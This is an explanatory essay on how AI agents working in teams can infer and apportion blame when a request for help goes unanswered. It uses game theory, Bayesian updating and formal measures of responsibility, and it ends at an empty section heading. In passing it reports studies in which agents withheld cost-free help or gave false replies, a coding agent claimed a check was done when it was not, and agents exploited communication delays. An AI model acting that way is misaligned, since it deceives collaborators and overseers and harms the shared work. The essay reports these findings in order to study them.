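# How AI agents should assign blame when others may not have seen a request for help

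## The problem of an unanswered request

AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks with some independence, now often work in groups. They message each other to ask for things they need, such as a file, a decision or a check on their work, and sometimes get no answer. The asking agent must then decide what to believe about the other agent and how to treat it afterwards. These are questions for game theory and the philosophy of blame, and partly for the engineers who build message systems.

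Suppose two agents maintain a program together. Before releasing a new version, one agent posts a request to the other's queue, asking it to run the database tests before six. By six, it has received no reply. It releases the new version, which fails because of a fault the tests would have caught. The next morning, the agent that didn't reply posts its own request, and the first agent has to decide whether to help.

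All it has to go on is silence, which here means a request for help that gets no response, whatever the reason.

### Why requests go unanswered

A request can go unanswered for at least five reasons, and the silence is the same in each case. The request may never have reached the other agent's queue, or it may have reached the queue but not been read. The agent may have read it but been unable to help, perhaps because it had no access to the database. It may have read the request and assumed that a third agent would run the tests. Or it may have read the request, been able to run the tests and chosen not to. The first two cases are missed requests, and the last is a refusal.

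Messages fail to arrive often enough that engineers study the problem in its own right. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 29,000 runs, deliberately disrupted communication between language-model agents. One part of the study disturbed the network at a low level and recorded what the agents experienced. A fixed delay appeared as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%. Lost packets, reset connections and temporary splits in the network also produced timeouts, so an agent could not identify the cause from the timeout alone. When the study dropped a request for action altogether, the agent at the other end had nothing to work on, through no fault of its own, and on three of the five sets of tasks no run in the matched comparison succeeded. Identifying why a message went unanswered is an old difficulty in distributed computing.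 A textbook chapter published by Manning explains that a sender cannot distinguish loss, delay and a crash from its own side, and that a timeout may only mean the other machine was slow.

A message can also arrive and go unread. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each member of an agent team has a mailbox file. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the program reports a message as sent once it has written the message to that file, so "sent" means only that the message is in the mailbox. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* lists several ways that messages between separate sessions can be delayed or lost. A busy agent reads its messages only between tool calls. A session can hold a message for a human's approval and, by default, drop it after five minutes without an answer. In versions before 2.1.236, a rapid burst of messages could exceed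 what the receiving session accepted, and the receiver discarded the excess while the sender saw those messages reported as sent. Current versions warn the sender in many of these cases. Anthropic calls a message "refused" when the receiving session's settings discard it, but this report counts it as a missed request, because the receiving agent never had a chance to decide.

Even with a transcript, it is hard to tell whether an agent that didn't help was unable to. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 456 runs in which communication or deliberation broke down, and in 186 of them an agent contributed little or nothing. That category combines blank replies, abstentions and mere repetition, so it does not separate agents that had nothing to contribute from agents that held back. An agent that leaves the job to a third agent is hard to classify for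 a different reason. It saw the request and could have helped, so its silence is a refusal by the definition above, but it expected the asker to get help anyway.

Experimenters can sometimes be sure that a request was delivered. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of coding agents build different features in the same body of code, with a message tool that put each message straight into the partner's next prompt. In one failed run, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred. The partner never replied, and both carried on with assumptions that did not match. The question was certainly in the partner's prompt, but it is much harder to tell whether the partner ignored it or lost track of it.

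AI agents sometimes withhold help even when they lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed. Agents lost nothing by sending it, could see every request addressed to them, and had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. GPT-5-mini answered 45.4% of requests truthfully and OpenAI's o3 answered 60.1%. To test whether the models were unwilling or unable to cooperate, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system automatically fulfilled every request, o3 reached 94.9% of the best possible result, so it could ask for what it needed and finish its tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to respond, the result fell to 15.2%. Late and false replies contributed to that low figure as well as outright withholding,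 and all eight models tested date from 2025. Still, an agent asking for help can't safely assume that every colleague has goodwill.

### The helping game

A small game shows the consequences of guessing wrong. Two agents meet repeatedly, and each asks the other for help in every round. Help raises the receiver's payoff by b = 5 and lowers the giver's by c = 1. The table gives the payoffs for one round, with agent A's first, assuming both agents see every request.

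| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **A refuses** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gets 1 more by refusing than by helping, whatever B does: 5 instead of 4 if B helps, and 0 instead of −1 if B refuses. The same is true for B. But if both refuse, each gets 0, while each would get 4 if both helped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) point out in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* that the game has this form whenever the agent receiving help gains more than the helper loses. If the agents meet only once, mutual refusal is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither agent can gain by changing just its own choice.

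Repetition changes the calculation, because an agent that refuses today may not be helped tomorrow. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to this one. (Glynatsi and her coauthors treat δ as the probability of another round, which leads to the same arithmetic.) Suppose B helps until A refuses once and then never helps again, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. If A always helps, it earns 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ). If A refuses, it earns 5 now and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when δ is 0.2 or more, which is the ratio c/b. At δ = 0.9, A earns 40 by always helping and 5 by refusing.

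Tit-for-tat is a gentler strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last observed move. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, credit it to Axelrod and Hamilton and list its usual advantages: it does well with other cooperators, avoids exploitation, leaves a way back to cooperation after an accident and is easy to explain to a partner. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that refuses once and then makes amends earns 5, then −1 while its partner retaliates, then 4 in every later round. At δ = 0.9 that comes to 36.5, less than the 40 it would have earned by never refusing. The milder punishment deters refusal here because the agent gives future rounds so much weight. With other payoffs, tit-for-tat can fail to deter refusal where grim trigger succeeds. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a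 Markov Decision Process?*, works through a prisoner's dilemma in which grim trigger needs a discount factor of 1/2 and tit-for-tat needs 2/3, whereas both need only 0.2 in the helping game.

All of this assumes that an agent can recognize a refusal. Suppose the other agent sees each request with probability q = 0.9, independently of the rest. Two agents that always want to help will both see their requests in 81% of rounds. The chance that no request goes unanswered in ten rounds is about 12%.

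Grim trigger would end nearly all of these friendships within ten rounds, even though nobody in them has refused anything. Tit-for-tat can set off a retaliation spiral, in which each side mistakes the other's punishment for a new offence. Something similar happens when bystanders judge. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) discusses a rule that marks anyone who withholds help as bad, even if the partner they refused was bad. Under that rule, a few involuntary failures are enough to spread bad reputations until everyone defects.

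Excusing every silence fails too. If A helps no matter what, B can refuse every time and earn an average of 4.5 a round, instead of the 3.6 it would earn by helping whenever it saw a request. A meanwhile loses 0.9 a round. In simulations by Glynatsi and her coauthors, populations of cooperators sometimes drifted towards so much forgiveness that defectors could take over again. Language models show signs of the same opportunism. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), agents played a prisoner's dilemma with slow communication. As the delay grew, they began to exploit slower responses without being told to, though very long delays reduced the exploitation again. A delay is not a missed request, but an agent can use either as an excuse for not helping.

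### An error that runs one way

Game theorists distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an implementation error, an agent means to help but fails to. For example, a colleague reads the request and starts the tests, but then its machine crashes. In a perception error, an observer wrongly records what an agent did. The colleague might run the tests and report the results, but the asker's software files the report under the wrong task, and the asker records a refusal. A missed request has the same effect on the game as an implementation error, because a willing agent gives no help. But a colleague whose machine crashed may know that it failed someone and can apologise, while one that never saw the request doesn't know anything went wrong.

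Many models allow errors in both directions. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022), an agent that means to defect may cooperate by accident, and one that means to cooperate may defect. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024), bystanders may mistake help for refusal or refusal for help with equal probability. Missed requests cause errors in only one direction. With q = 0.9, a colleague that is willing and able to help does so nine times in ten and stays silent once in ten. An unwilling colleague always stays silent, whether or not it saw the request. An agent that helps must therefore have seen the request and been willing, but one that stays silent may or may not have been willing. Sasaki and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their model and call it unilaterality. Their example is a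 shortage of resources, which stops an agent that wants to help but makes no difference to what an unwilling agent does.

The asymmetry depends on the asker being able to recognise help. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* includes a case in which observers mistake a refusal for help. It does so because defectors have an incentive to misrepresent what they did. Khatua and colleagues describe a coding agent that reported a promised check as finished when the merged code did not contain it. Faulty channels can also produce false help unintentionally. When Zhou and colleagues removed part of a message but left it readable, 76.2% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate warning. The helping game leaves out such cases by assuming that the asker can verify help, as it could verify a full set of test results.

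A game's monitoring structure specifies what each agent can see of the others' actions. Under perfect monitoring, every agent sees exactly what the others did. For example, both agents could read a reliable log showing that the colleague opened the request at four o'clock and declined it. Under public monitoring, all agents see the same imperfect signal, such as a shared board showing "no reply by six". The board could make the silence common knowledge, but it would not show why the colleague had not replied. Under private monitoring, each agent sees its own signal and does not know what the others saw.

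Missed requests are usually a case of private monitoring, because the asker can see only its own outbox and the colleague can see only its own inbox. So when the asker later withholds help, it believes it is responding to an offence, but a colleague that never saw the request gets a refusal for no apparent reason.

### Facts, blame and response

The asker has to work out what happened, who deserves blame, and what response will lead to good behaviour later. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have quite different answers.

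Good enough records would settle most factual questions about what happened, and researchers who study failure attribution in groups of agents rely on such records. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes how an automatic system goes through the complete history of a run to identify the responsible agents and the critical steps. An agent whose request has gone unanswered has only its own part of that history.

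Even the full history would not settle blame, because blame depends on what an agent ought to have done, which a log does not contain. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which two analysts judge the same failed run differently because one expected the agents to search the web first and the other thought it acceptable to start with code. In the testing case, the colleague may well deserve blame for missing the request if the log shows that it had switched off its notifications an hour earlier to avoid extra work. But few people would blame the colleague if it read the request and refused because it was busy stopping a leak of customer data.

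The choice of response depends on its future effects, so it may not match the asker's judgment of whether a colleague is to blame. Garrido-Merchán notes that when agents see only a noisy signal of each other's actions, a rule that punishes bad signals must sometimes punish an innocent partner, and the deterrent effect has to justify that harm. An asker might therefore have a reason to withhold help from a colleague it thinks is probably innocent, if a known policy of ignoring silence would teach every colleague to stay silent. It might also have a reason to keep helping a colleague it is nearly sure refused, if retaliation would make both of them lose many rounds of help worth 4 each.

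## From silence to a degree of blame

An asker that has heard nothing can still estimate how likely it is that the other agent saw its request. It needs two numbers: the observation probability q, and the chance h that an agent helps once it has seen a request. A silent agent may have seen the request and given no help, which has probability q(1 − h), or it may never have seen the request, which has probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that a silent agent saw the request is q(1 − h) as a share of those two probabilities together:

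P(saw | silent) = q(1 − h) / (1 − qh)

With q = 0.9 and h = 0.95, the chance that a silent colleague saw the request is 0.045/0.145, or about 31%. The colleague most likely missed the request, even though nine requests in ten get through. A colleague this helpful acts on nearly everything it sees, so most of its silences come from the few requests it doesn't see. Other values of q and h give very different results.

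| Chance of seeing a request (q) | Chance of helping once seen (h) | Chance that a silent agent saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 82% |

The better the channel, the more strongly each silence suggests that the colleague saw the request and didn't answer. If an asker moves its requests from a queue with q = 0.9 to one with q = 0.99, fewer will go unanswered, but when one does, the asker should put the chance that the colleague saw it at 83%, even though the colleague is just as helpful as before.

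A colleague that saw a request and stayed silent may have been unable to help, which is not a refusal. If that is true in half of such cases, then with q = 0.9 and h = 0.95, the chance that a given silence was a refusal is about 16%.

### Repeated silence

The formula takes h as known, but an asker often doesn't know what sort of colleague it has. Suppose that 95% of colleagues are willing helpers with h = 0.95 and the other 5% are constant refusers. A willing helper is silent with probability 0.145 and a constant refuser with probability 1. The odds that the colleague is a constant refuser start at 1 to 19, and each silence multiplies them by 1/0.145, or about 6.9. The probability that the colleague is a constant refuser is therefore 27% after one silence, 71% after two and 95% after three.

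If an agent helps even once, the probability that it always refuses returns to zero. An agent that refuses only half of the requests it sees is harder to identify, because it helps in 45% of rounds, and each time the odds that it is a refuser fall by nearly half.

All this assumes that each request is missed or seen independently of the others, but many real faults persist. A receiving session whose settings discard messages will discard the second and third requests along with the first. Suppose the overall chance of a miss is still 10%, but a single fault causes all the misses, so that the channel works for every request with probability 0.9 and for none with probability 0.1. A willing helper is then silent three times in a row with probability 0.1001, compared with 0.003 if misses are independent.

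| Silences in a row | Chance of a constant refuser, independent misses | Chance of a constant refuser, one broken channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 71% | 34% |
| 3 | 95% | 34% |

The figure in the last column never passes 34.5%, no matter how many more silences follow. A dead channel or a hostile colleague would produce repeated silence, so the asker learns almost nothing from each additional one.

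Even a small chance of a lasting fault limits how much an asker can learn from silence. If misses are otherwise independent but there is a 1% chance that the channel is dead throughout, three silences put the probability that the colleague is a constant refuser at 80%, and no number of silences can raise it above 84%. To be more certain, the asker needs other evidence, such as the colleague's answer to a different message sent through the same channel.

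### Responsibility and blame as numbers

To turn the probability that the colleague saw the request into a degree of blame, the asker also needs a rule for how much blame the colleague would deserve if all the facts were known. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; journal version 2004) sets out two such rules.

An agent's degree of responsibility measures how close an outcome came to depending on that agent's action. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action, the agent's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). It is zero if the action was not a cause at all. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has responsibility 1. In an election won 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k = 5 and each voter has responsibility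 1/6. Chockler reported in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that the measure agrees qualitatively with how people assign responsibility.

In the testing case, the release would not have failed if the colleague had run the tests, so k = 0 and the colleague's responsibility is 1. If the release also needed a security check from a second colleague, and that colleague was silent too, running the tests alone would not have saved it. For either colleague's action to have made the difference, the other would have had to act too, so k = 1 and each colleague's responsibility falls to 1/2. The measure is designed to reflect whether there were other causes, so a colleague becomes less responsible when somebody else also failed, though this may seem odd.

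Responsibility does not depend on what an agent knew. A colleague that never saw the request could still have run the tests, so it also has responsibility 1.

The degree of blame accounts for what the agent knew. It is the agent's expected responsibility, which is the average of its responsibility in each situation it considered possible before it acted, weighted by the probability it gave that situation. Chockler and Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and no marksman knows who has the live bullets. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

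To apply this to a silent agent, we can treat the asker not getting the help it requested as the outcome. A colleague that read the request and could have helped knew that the outcome depended on whether it did, so its degree of blame is 1. A colleague with an empty inbox had to consider both that nobody had asked and that a request had been lost. If requests come on one day in five and one in ten goes missing, the inbox is empty on 82% of days, 80% because nobody asked and 2% because the request was lost. The colleague's degree of blame is therefore 2/82, or about 0.024.

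The degree of blame depends on which outcome the asker blames the colleague for. If that outcome is the failed release, and the colleague believed that only one release in five had a serious fault, the colleague's degree of blame is 0.2 even if it read the request and refused.

### Whose uncertainty?

The colleague with the empty inbox was unsure whether anyone needed its help, and its degree of blame is an average over that uncertainty. The asker is unsure what the colleague saw. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, attributes this second problem to information being split across the agents' contexts.

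The asker can also average over its own uncertainty. Its expectation is 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.024, or about 0.33, using the 31% from above and assuming that any colleague that saw the request could help. If the colleague was unable to help in half the cases where it saw the request and stayed silent, the expectation is 0.17.

These figures are a different kind of number from the marksmen's 1/10. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10, and a complete record of what he knew would confirm it. A colleague's degree of blame in the example is either 1 or close to 0, and 0.33 is the asker's estimate before it finds out which. Reading the colleague's logs would move that estimate to one of those two values, but it would not change what the colleague believed when it acted.

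If an asker withholds a third of its help because its estimate is 0.33, it will be too harsh on most silent colleagues and too lenient on the rest. It may still have to do something like this, because it can only act on the evidence it has. But it shouldn't tell the colleague or anyone else that the colleague is one-third to blame.

### Beliefs an agent ought to have had

An agent can escape blame on this measure by having bad beliefs. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has blanks gets a degree of blame of 0 even when his shot kills the prisoner. Chockler and Halpern deal with this by letting the judge choose whose beliefs to use. Their example is a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed. But a lawyer might argue that the side effect was well documented and that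 the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high given the beliefs the doctor would have had with that information.

Judging a colleague by what it ought to have known can also change its degree of blame when its inbox is empty. Suppose a request for tests is sent on nine release days in ten, and everyone on the team can see the release calendar. On a release day, the probability that an empty inbox is due to a lost request is then 0.09/0.19, or 47%. A colleague that didn't know what day it was may honestly have put the chance at 2.4%. If it ought to have known, its degree of blame is 0.47.

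Chockler and Halpern also mention a third set of beliefs, those the agent has after the event, and note that different legal theories have used all three. Hindsight is a poor standard for missed requests. Once the colleague hears that the asker was waiting for it, the colleague is certain that the request existed, and its blame rises to 1 even though it had little reason to suspect a request at the time.

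What an agent ought to have believed depends on its job, and perhaps on whether it had a duty to look; the mathematics does not determine it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 test of how language models assign blame, treats whether an agent knew or should have foreseen the outcome separately from its duty to prevent it.

### The cost of helping

Chockler and Halpern say openly that their definitions leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives it had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later brought in the cost of the alternatives. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give a slightly simplified version of their formula:

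blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent thought the bad outcome was under its action than under the alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent than its action did, or zero if the alternative would have cost less. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it determines how much the extra cost reduces blame. If the agent had several alternatives, its blame is the highest value among them.

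Suppose N = 10 and a colleague read the request, so δ = 1. If helping has its normal cost of 1, the colleague's blame for refusing is 0.9. If the colleague was busy stopping a leak of customer data, and the cost of leaving that job was 8, its blame is 0.2. The asker can't see this cost or the colleague's inbox, so it has to estimate the cost too.

### Knowing how to prevent the outcome

In all of these measures, an agent's ignorance lowers its blame by degrees. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) instead proposes an all-or-nothing condition. An agent is blameworthy for an outcome only if the outcome happened and the agent knew how to prevent it. To know how, the agent must have had an available action that would have prevented the outcome in every situation it could not tell apart from the real one.

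In their example, a self-driving truck loses its brakes as it approaches an intersection, turns on its flashing lights and broadcasts a radio distress signal that includes its exact speed. The driver of an ordinary car sees the lights but can't receive the signal. She knows that either slowing down or speeding up would prevent a crash, but without the truck's speed she can't tell which. She slows down, and they collide. She could have prevented the collision but didn't know how, so Naumov and Tao don't count her as blameworthy. A self-driving car that received the signal and still slowed down would be blameworthy.

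A colleague with an empty inbox on release day can be in the driver's position. It may strongly suspect that a request has gone missing, but if the request could have been for database tests or a security check, and there is time for only one, neither is sure to help. The same is true in the helping game. Each agent there asks for help every round, so an agent with an empty inbox knows it missed a request but not what its partner wanted.

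The condition has an awkward consequence when the colleague could only ever be asked to do one thing, such as run the database tests. The colleague could run them every day without being asked, which would prevent the bad outcome in every situation it can't rule out. It therefore counts as knowing how to prevent the outcome, and is blameworthy even though it never saw the request. Naumov and Tao's definition has no term for the cost of all those unnecessary tests. The definition can also assign too little blame, because the action must be certain to work. If the tests miss one serious fault in a hundred, a colleague that read the request and refused is not blameworthy for the failed release. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula handles both cases, since the cost of daily testing would reduce the first colleague's blame and the second would have a δ of about 0.99 times the chance of a serious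 fault.

The condition is therefore more useful as a test of whether the colleague had what it needed to act than as a complete account of blame. Before doing any arithmetic, an asker could check whether the colleague would have known what to do if it had seen only what was in its inbox.

### The asker's duty to warn

Sometimes one agent could have prevented an outcome, but a different agent knew how. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) studies this using the 1969 killing of Tatiana Tarasoff, a student in Berkeley. Her killer had told a university psychiatrist that he intended to murder her. In the paper's model of the case, her parents could have saved her by taking her away at the right time, but they didn't know when that was, while the university could estimate it. The parents are therefore not blameworthy. Naumov and Tao define a second kind of blame for the university,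 because it knew how the parents could have prevented the death. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in such a position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include a warning.

An agent whose request goes missing is in the university's position. It knew that the tests were needed and that the colleague could run them, so by Naumov and Tao's definition it is blameworthy in this second sense for the tests not being run.

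But it did send a request. The definition leaves that out, because it covers only what each party knew before anyone acted and whether the bad outcome followed. The court's standard of reasonable care is more helpful. If an asker knows that one request in ten goes missing and sends only one message about something important, it takes a 10% risk that the colleague will never hear of it. A second message through an independent channel would cut the risk to 1%. Whether one message is enough presumably depends on what is at stake, but an asker that relied on one has some reason to examine its own conduct before it blames the colleague.

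### Groups that could have coordinated

Perhaps neither agent acted badly on its own, and the problem was how they worked together. Friedenberg and Halpern begin with a hundred fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman believes, correctly, that at least ten others will overfish anyway, so his own choice makes almost no difference, and his δ and his blame are both close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern find this unsatisfactory because the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

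They therefore ask what it would have cost the group to coordinate. The formula keeps the same form, but δ is now how much some joint effort, such as installing sensors or fining anyone who overfished, would have lowered the chance of the bad outcome, and the cost is that of the joint effort. The group has little blame if the fishermen had no common language and coordination was nearly impossible, but a lot if a cheap and effective scheme was available.

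Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. A member's share is the average amount it adds to the group's blame when members join the group one at a time, taken over all possible joining orders. This is the only division in which the shares add up to the group's total blame, members' names don't affect their shares, and no member gets less blame for contributing more.

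A committee of seven that fails to pass a bill illustrates the method. Relative to the beliefs of one member who voted no, the group's blame is about 0.39 and hers is 0.073. If she had had less to lose by changing her vote, her share would have been 0.12. Another member with the same beliefs voted yes but still has a blame of 0.022, because she could have helped put pressure on the others.

An asker and a colleague whose messages get lost can be judged the same way. If adding a second channel would have cut the chance of a miss from 10% to 1%, then δ is 0.09. With an extra cost of 1 and N = 10, the pair's blame for a missed request is 0.081. If the asker could have set up the channel alone and the colleague could not, the asker gets all the blame. If setting it up required both of them, each gets about 0.04. These numbers are small because misses were already uncommon, and they don't depend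 on anyone having refused anything.

### Dividing a shortfall in performance

An asker that works with the same colleagues for months may care less about one failed release than about how much the team is losing overall and who is responsible. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) starts from the team's inefficiency, Δ. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and Δ is the expected total reward under the best joint policy minus the expected total reward under the policies the agents actually follow.

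The simplest way to divide Δ is by marginal contribution, where an agent's blame is the amount by which it could improve the team's reward by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. This fails when the reward depends on agents acting together. Suppose a release adds 5 to the team's reward if one colleague runs the tests and another does the security check, and adds nothing otherwise. Each job subtracts 1. If both do their jobs, the team earns 3. If neither does, it earns 0, so Δ = 3. Doing one job without the other would earn −1, so neither colleague could have improved the reward alone and, by marginal contribution, neither is to blame.

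The Shapley value gives a more sensible answer. It averages what each colleague adds over the two orders in which they could act. The first to reform recovers nothing and the second recovers 3, so each gets 1.5 of the blame. When both do their jobs, the first to start work brings the total to −1 and the second adds 4, so each gets 1.5 of the credit. Marginal contribution would compare the team with and without each colleague and give each a credit of 4, a total of 8 for a release that earned 3.

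Triantafyllou and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in a simulation where four agents were rewarded if enough of them chose a particular action, but none ever did. Marginal contribution assigned more blame in total than there was inefficiency when one agent would have been enough, and no blame when at least two were needed.

The Shapley value has its own flaw, which matters if the point of blame is to improve behaviour. It can blame an agent more for switching to an action that leaves the team better off. One of their proofs uses a game in which each of two agents can do nothing, do the job properly or botch it. The team earns 2 if at least one does the job properly and neither botches it, 0 if both do nothing, and 0.9 if anyone botches it. When both do nothing, either could have earned the team the full 2, and the Shapley value assigns each a blame of 1. If one agent switches from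 doing nothing to botching the job, the team's reward rises from 0 to 0.9. The other agent can no longer improve that reward, so the agent that botched the job is blamed for the whole remaining shortfall of 1.1, up from 1.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can assign blame that adds up to the full shortfall, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents that made no difference, and never blame an agent more for doing better. They propose a compromise called average participation. It assigns less than the full shortfall and, in most but not all comparisons, doesn't blame an agent more for doing better.

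### Blame when policies are uncertain

An asker usually has to estimate a colleague's policy from a few interactions. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a safeguard called Blackstone consistency. It is named after the English jurist who said it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this safeguard, an agent should never get more blame because the judge is unsure of its policy. To guarantee this, the judge considers every policy that is still plausible and assigns the lowest blame the agent would get under any of them.

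The most favourable policy a silent colleague could have is to help with every request it sees. While that policy remains plausible, the colleague gets no blame. Suppose the asker rules out any policy that made the observed silences less than 5% likely. A colleague that always helps when it sees a request has a 10% chance of being silent on any one request, so it gets no blame after one silence. The chance of two silences in a row is 1%, so after a second silence the asker rules that policy out. The most favourable policy left is to help with about 86% of the requests it sees. The colleague is then blamed only for refusing about one in seven of them, even though it has not yet helped with any.

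In the experiments by Triantafyllou and colleagues, using the best estimate of each policy typically over-blamed an agent, and did so more as uncertainty grew. The cautious version never over-blamed anyone but assigned less and less blame in total. They acknowledge that agents that expect reduced penalties have less reason to behave well. The calculation also relies on the earlier assumption of independence. If one broken channel could explain every silence, two silences are no less likely than one, and the asker can't rule out that a colleague was perfectly willing to help.

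### Blame for what an agent could not see

The best joint policy in the definition of Δ may depend on information the agents didn't have. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2021 framework, every policy is a function of the full state of the world, so the framework can't represent an agent that missed something. The helping game shows what happens if an asker uses the framework anyway.

Suppose agent A helps whenever it sees a request and agent B never helps. Each act of help adds 5 − 1 = 4 to the pair's total. With q = 0.9, A helps in nine rounds out of ten, so the pair earns 3.6 a round on average.

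| Benchmark | Best possible total | Shortfall (Δ) | A's blame | B's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents see every request | 8 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Agents see 90% of requests | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |

Marginal contribution and the Shapley value agree here, because one agent's help doesn't affect the value of the other's. With a fully informed benchmark, A gets a blame of 0.4 for requests it could not have seen. Its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an agent that sees every request and refuses one in ten. Even B's blame is too high, because B would have missed a tenth of its requests however willing it was. A benchmark that misses the same requests as the agents is fairer. The two benchmarks differ by 0.8, which is the loss caused by the channel, and whoever could have improved the channel is responsible for that loss.

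*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh the responsibility they may incur alongside their rewards. The fairer benchmark has a drawback for such agents, because being blamed only for the requests they saw would give them a reason to see fewer.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a later paper by Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), does model limited observation. It gives each agent an information state, which contains whatever the agent bases its decisions on, and uses that state to determine which actions can count as causes. The test for whether an action caused an outcome is to imagine a world in which the agent acted differently. The action can be part of the cause only if the agent, when it came to act in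 that world, would have had the same information as it actually had.

This does not excuse an agent that missed a request. If the colleague had run the tests, its inbox would still have been empty when it decided to run them. Its information state is therefore unchanged, and its failure to run the tests counts as a cause of the failed release. The asker's decision to release without the tests is also a cause, since it could have waited. If those are the only two causes and they have equal weight, the method gives each agent a responsibility of 1/2. The lost message can't be a cause, because only agents' actions qualify.

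Triantafyllou and colleagues measure responsibility, and they note that blame, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, also depends on the agent's beliefs. The colleague's responsibility of 1/2 therefore describes causation, and the asker would still have to allow for what the colleague knew before treating it as blame. The numbers also depend heavily on how a cause is defined. In simulated card games, fixing the problems that Triantafyllou and colleagues identified in earlier definitions changed the agents' responsibilities by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

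The method also assumes that the judge knows every agent's policy and all the random events that affected the outcome, including whether the message arrived. An asker who gets no reply knows neither. *BLADE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failures in teams of language-model agents, needs less information. It examines how information passed from one step to the next and whether agents used it, without being told the correct answer, but it still needs the complete record of a run, which the asker doesn't have.

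## Retaliation and forgiveness when requests are missed

An asker rarely has the records to settle who was to blame, but it still has to respond when the other agent next asks for help. Game theorists have studied simple rules for this, most of which depend only on what happened in the last round or two.

### How one missed request starts a spiral

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat in the helping game, and B misses A's request in round 2.

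| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | helps | helps | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | helps | misses the request | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | refuses | helps | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | helps | refuses | −1 | 5 |
| 5 | refuses | helps | 5 | −1 |

In round 3, A refuses because it got no help in round 2, while B helps because A helped it. In round 4, B retaliates for A's refusal and A returns B's help. The agents then take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2 a round instead of 4.

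A second missed request can end the exchange of help. During the alternation, only one agent is willing to help in any round, so if that agent misses the other's request, nobody helps. Both agents then refuse in every later round. Cooperation can't restart, because missing a request never makes an agent help when it would have refused.

Cooperation declines quickly under tit-for-tat. An agent helps only in return for help in the previous round, so help in round 10 depends on a chain of ten requests all getting through. With q = 0.9, the probability of this is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and by round 20 it is 12%. Two such chains run side by side, one starting with each agent's help in round 1, and it takes about 15 rounds on average for both to break. However long the relationship lasts, each agent can expect to earn a total of no more than 36, which two agents that always tried to help would each earn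 in ten rounds.

Most research on noisy games assumes instead that errors run in both directions. If an intended move flips with probability e, and x is the long-run share of rounds in which an agent helps, then

x = (1 − e)x + e(1 − x)

The solution is x = 1/2, however small e is. Two tit-for-tat agents end up helping half the time, and a lower error rate only delays the decline. *Include noise*, a page in the manual for the open-source tournament library Axelrod-Python, gives a short example in which one flipped move in round 4 starts an alternation and another in round 8 turns it into mutual refusal. With two-way errors, a third flip would eventually make one agent help by accident and restart some cooperation. Missed requests can't cause accidental help, so results from games with two-way noise probably make tit-for-tat look better than it would be here.

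### Forgiving some silences

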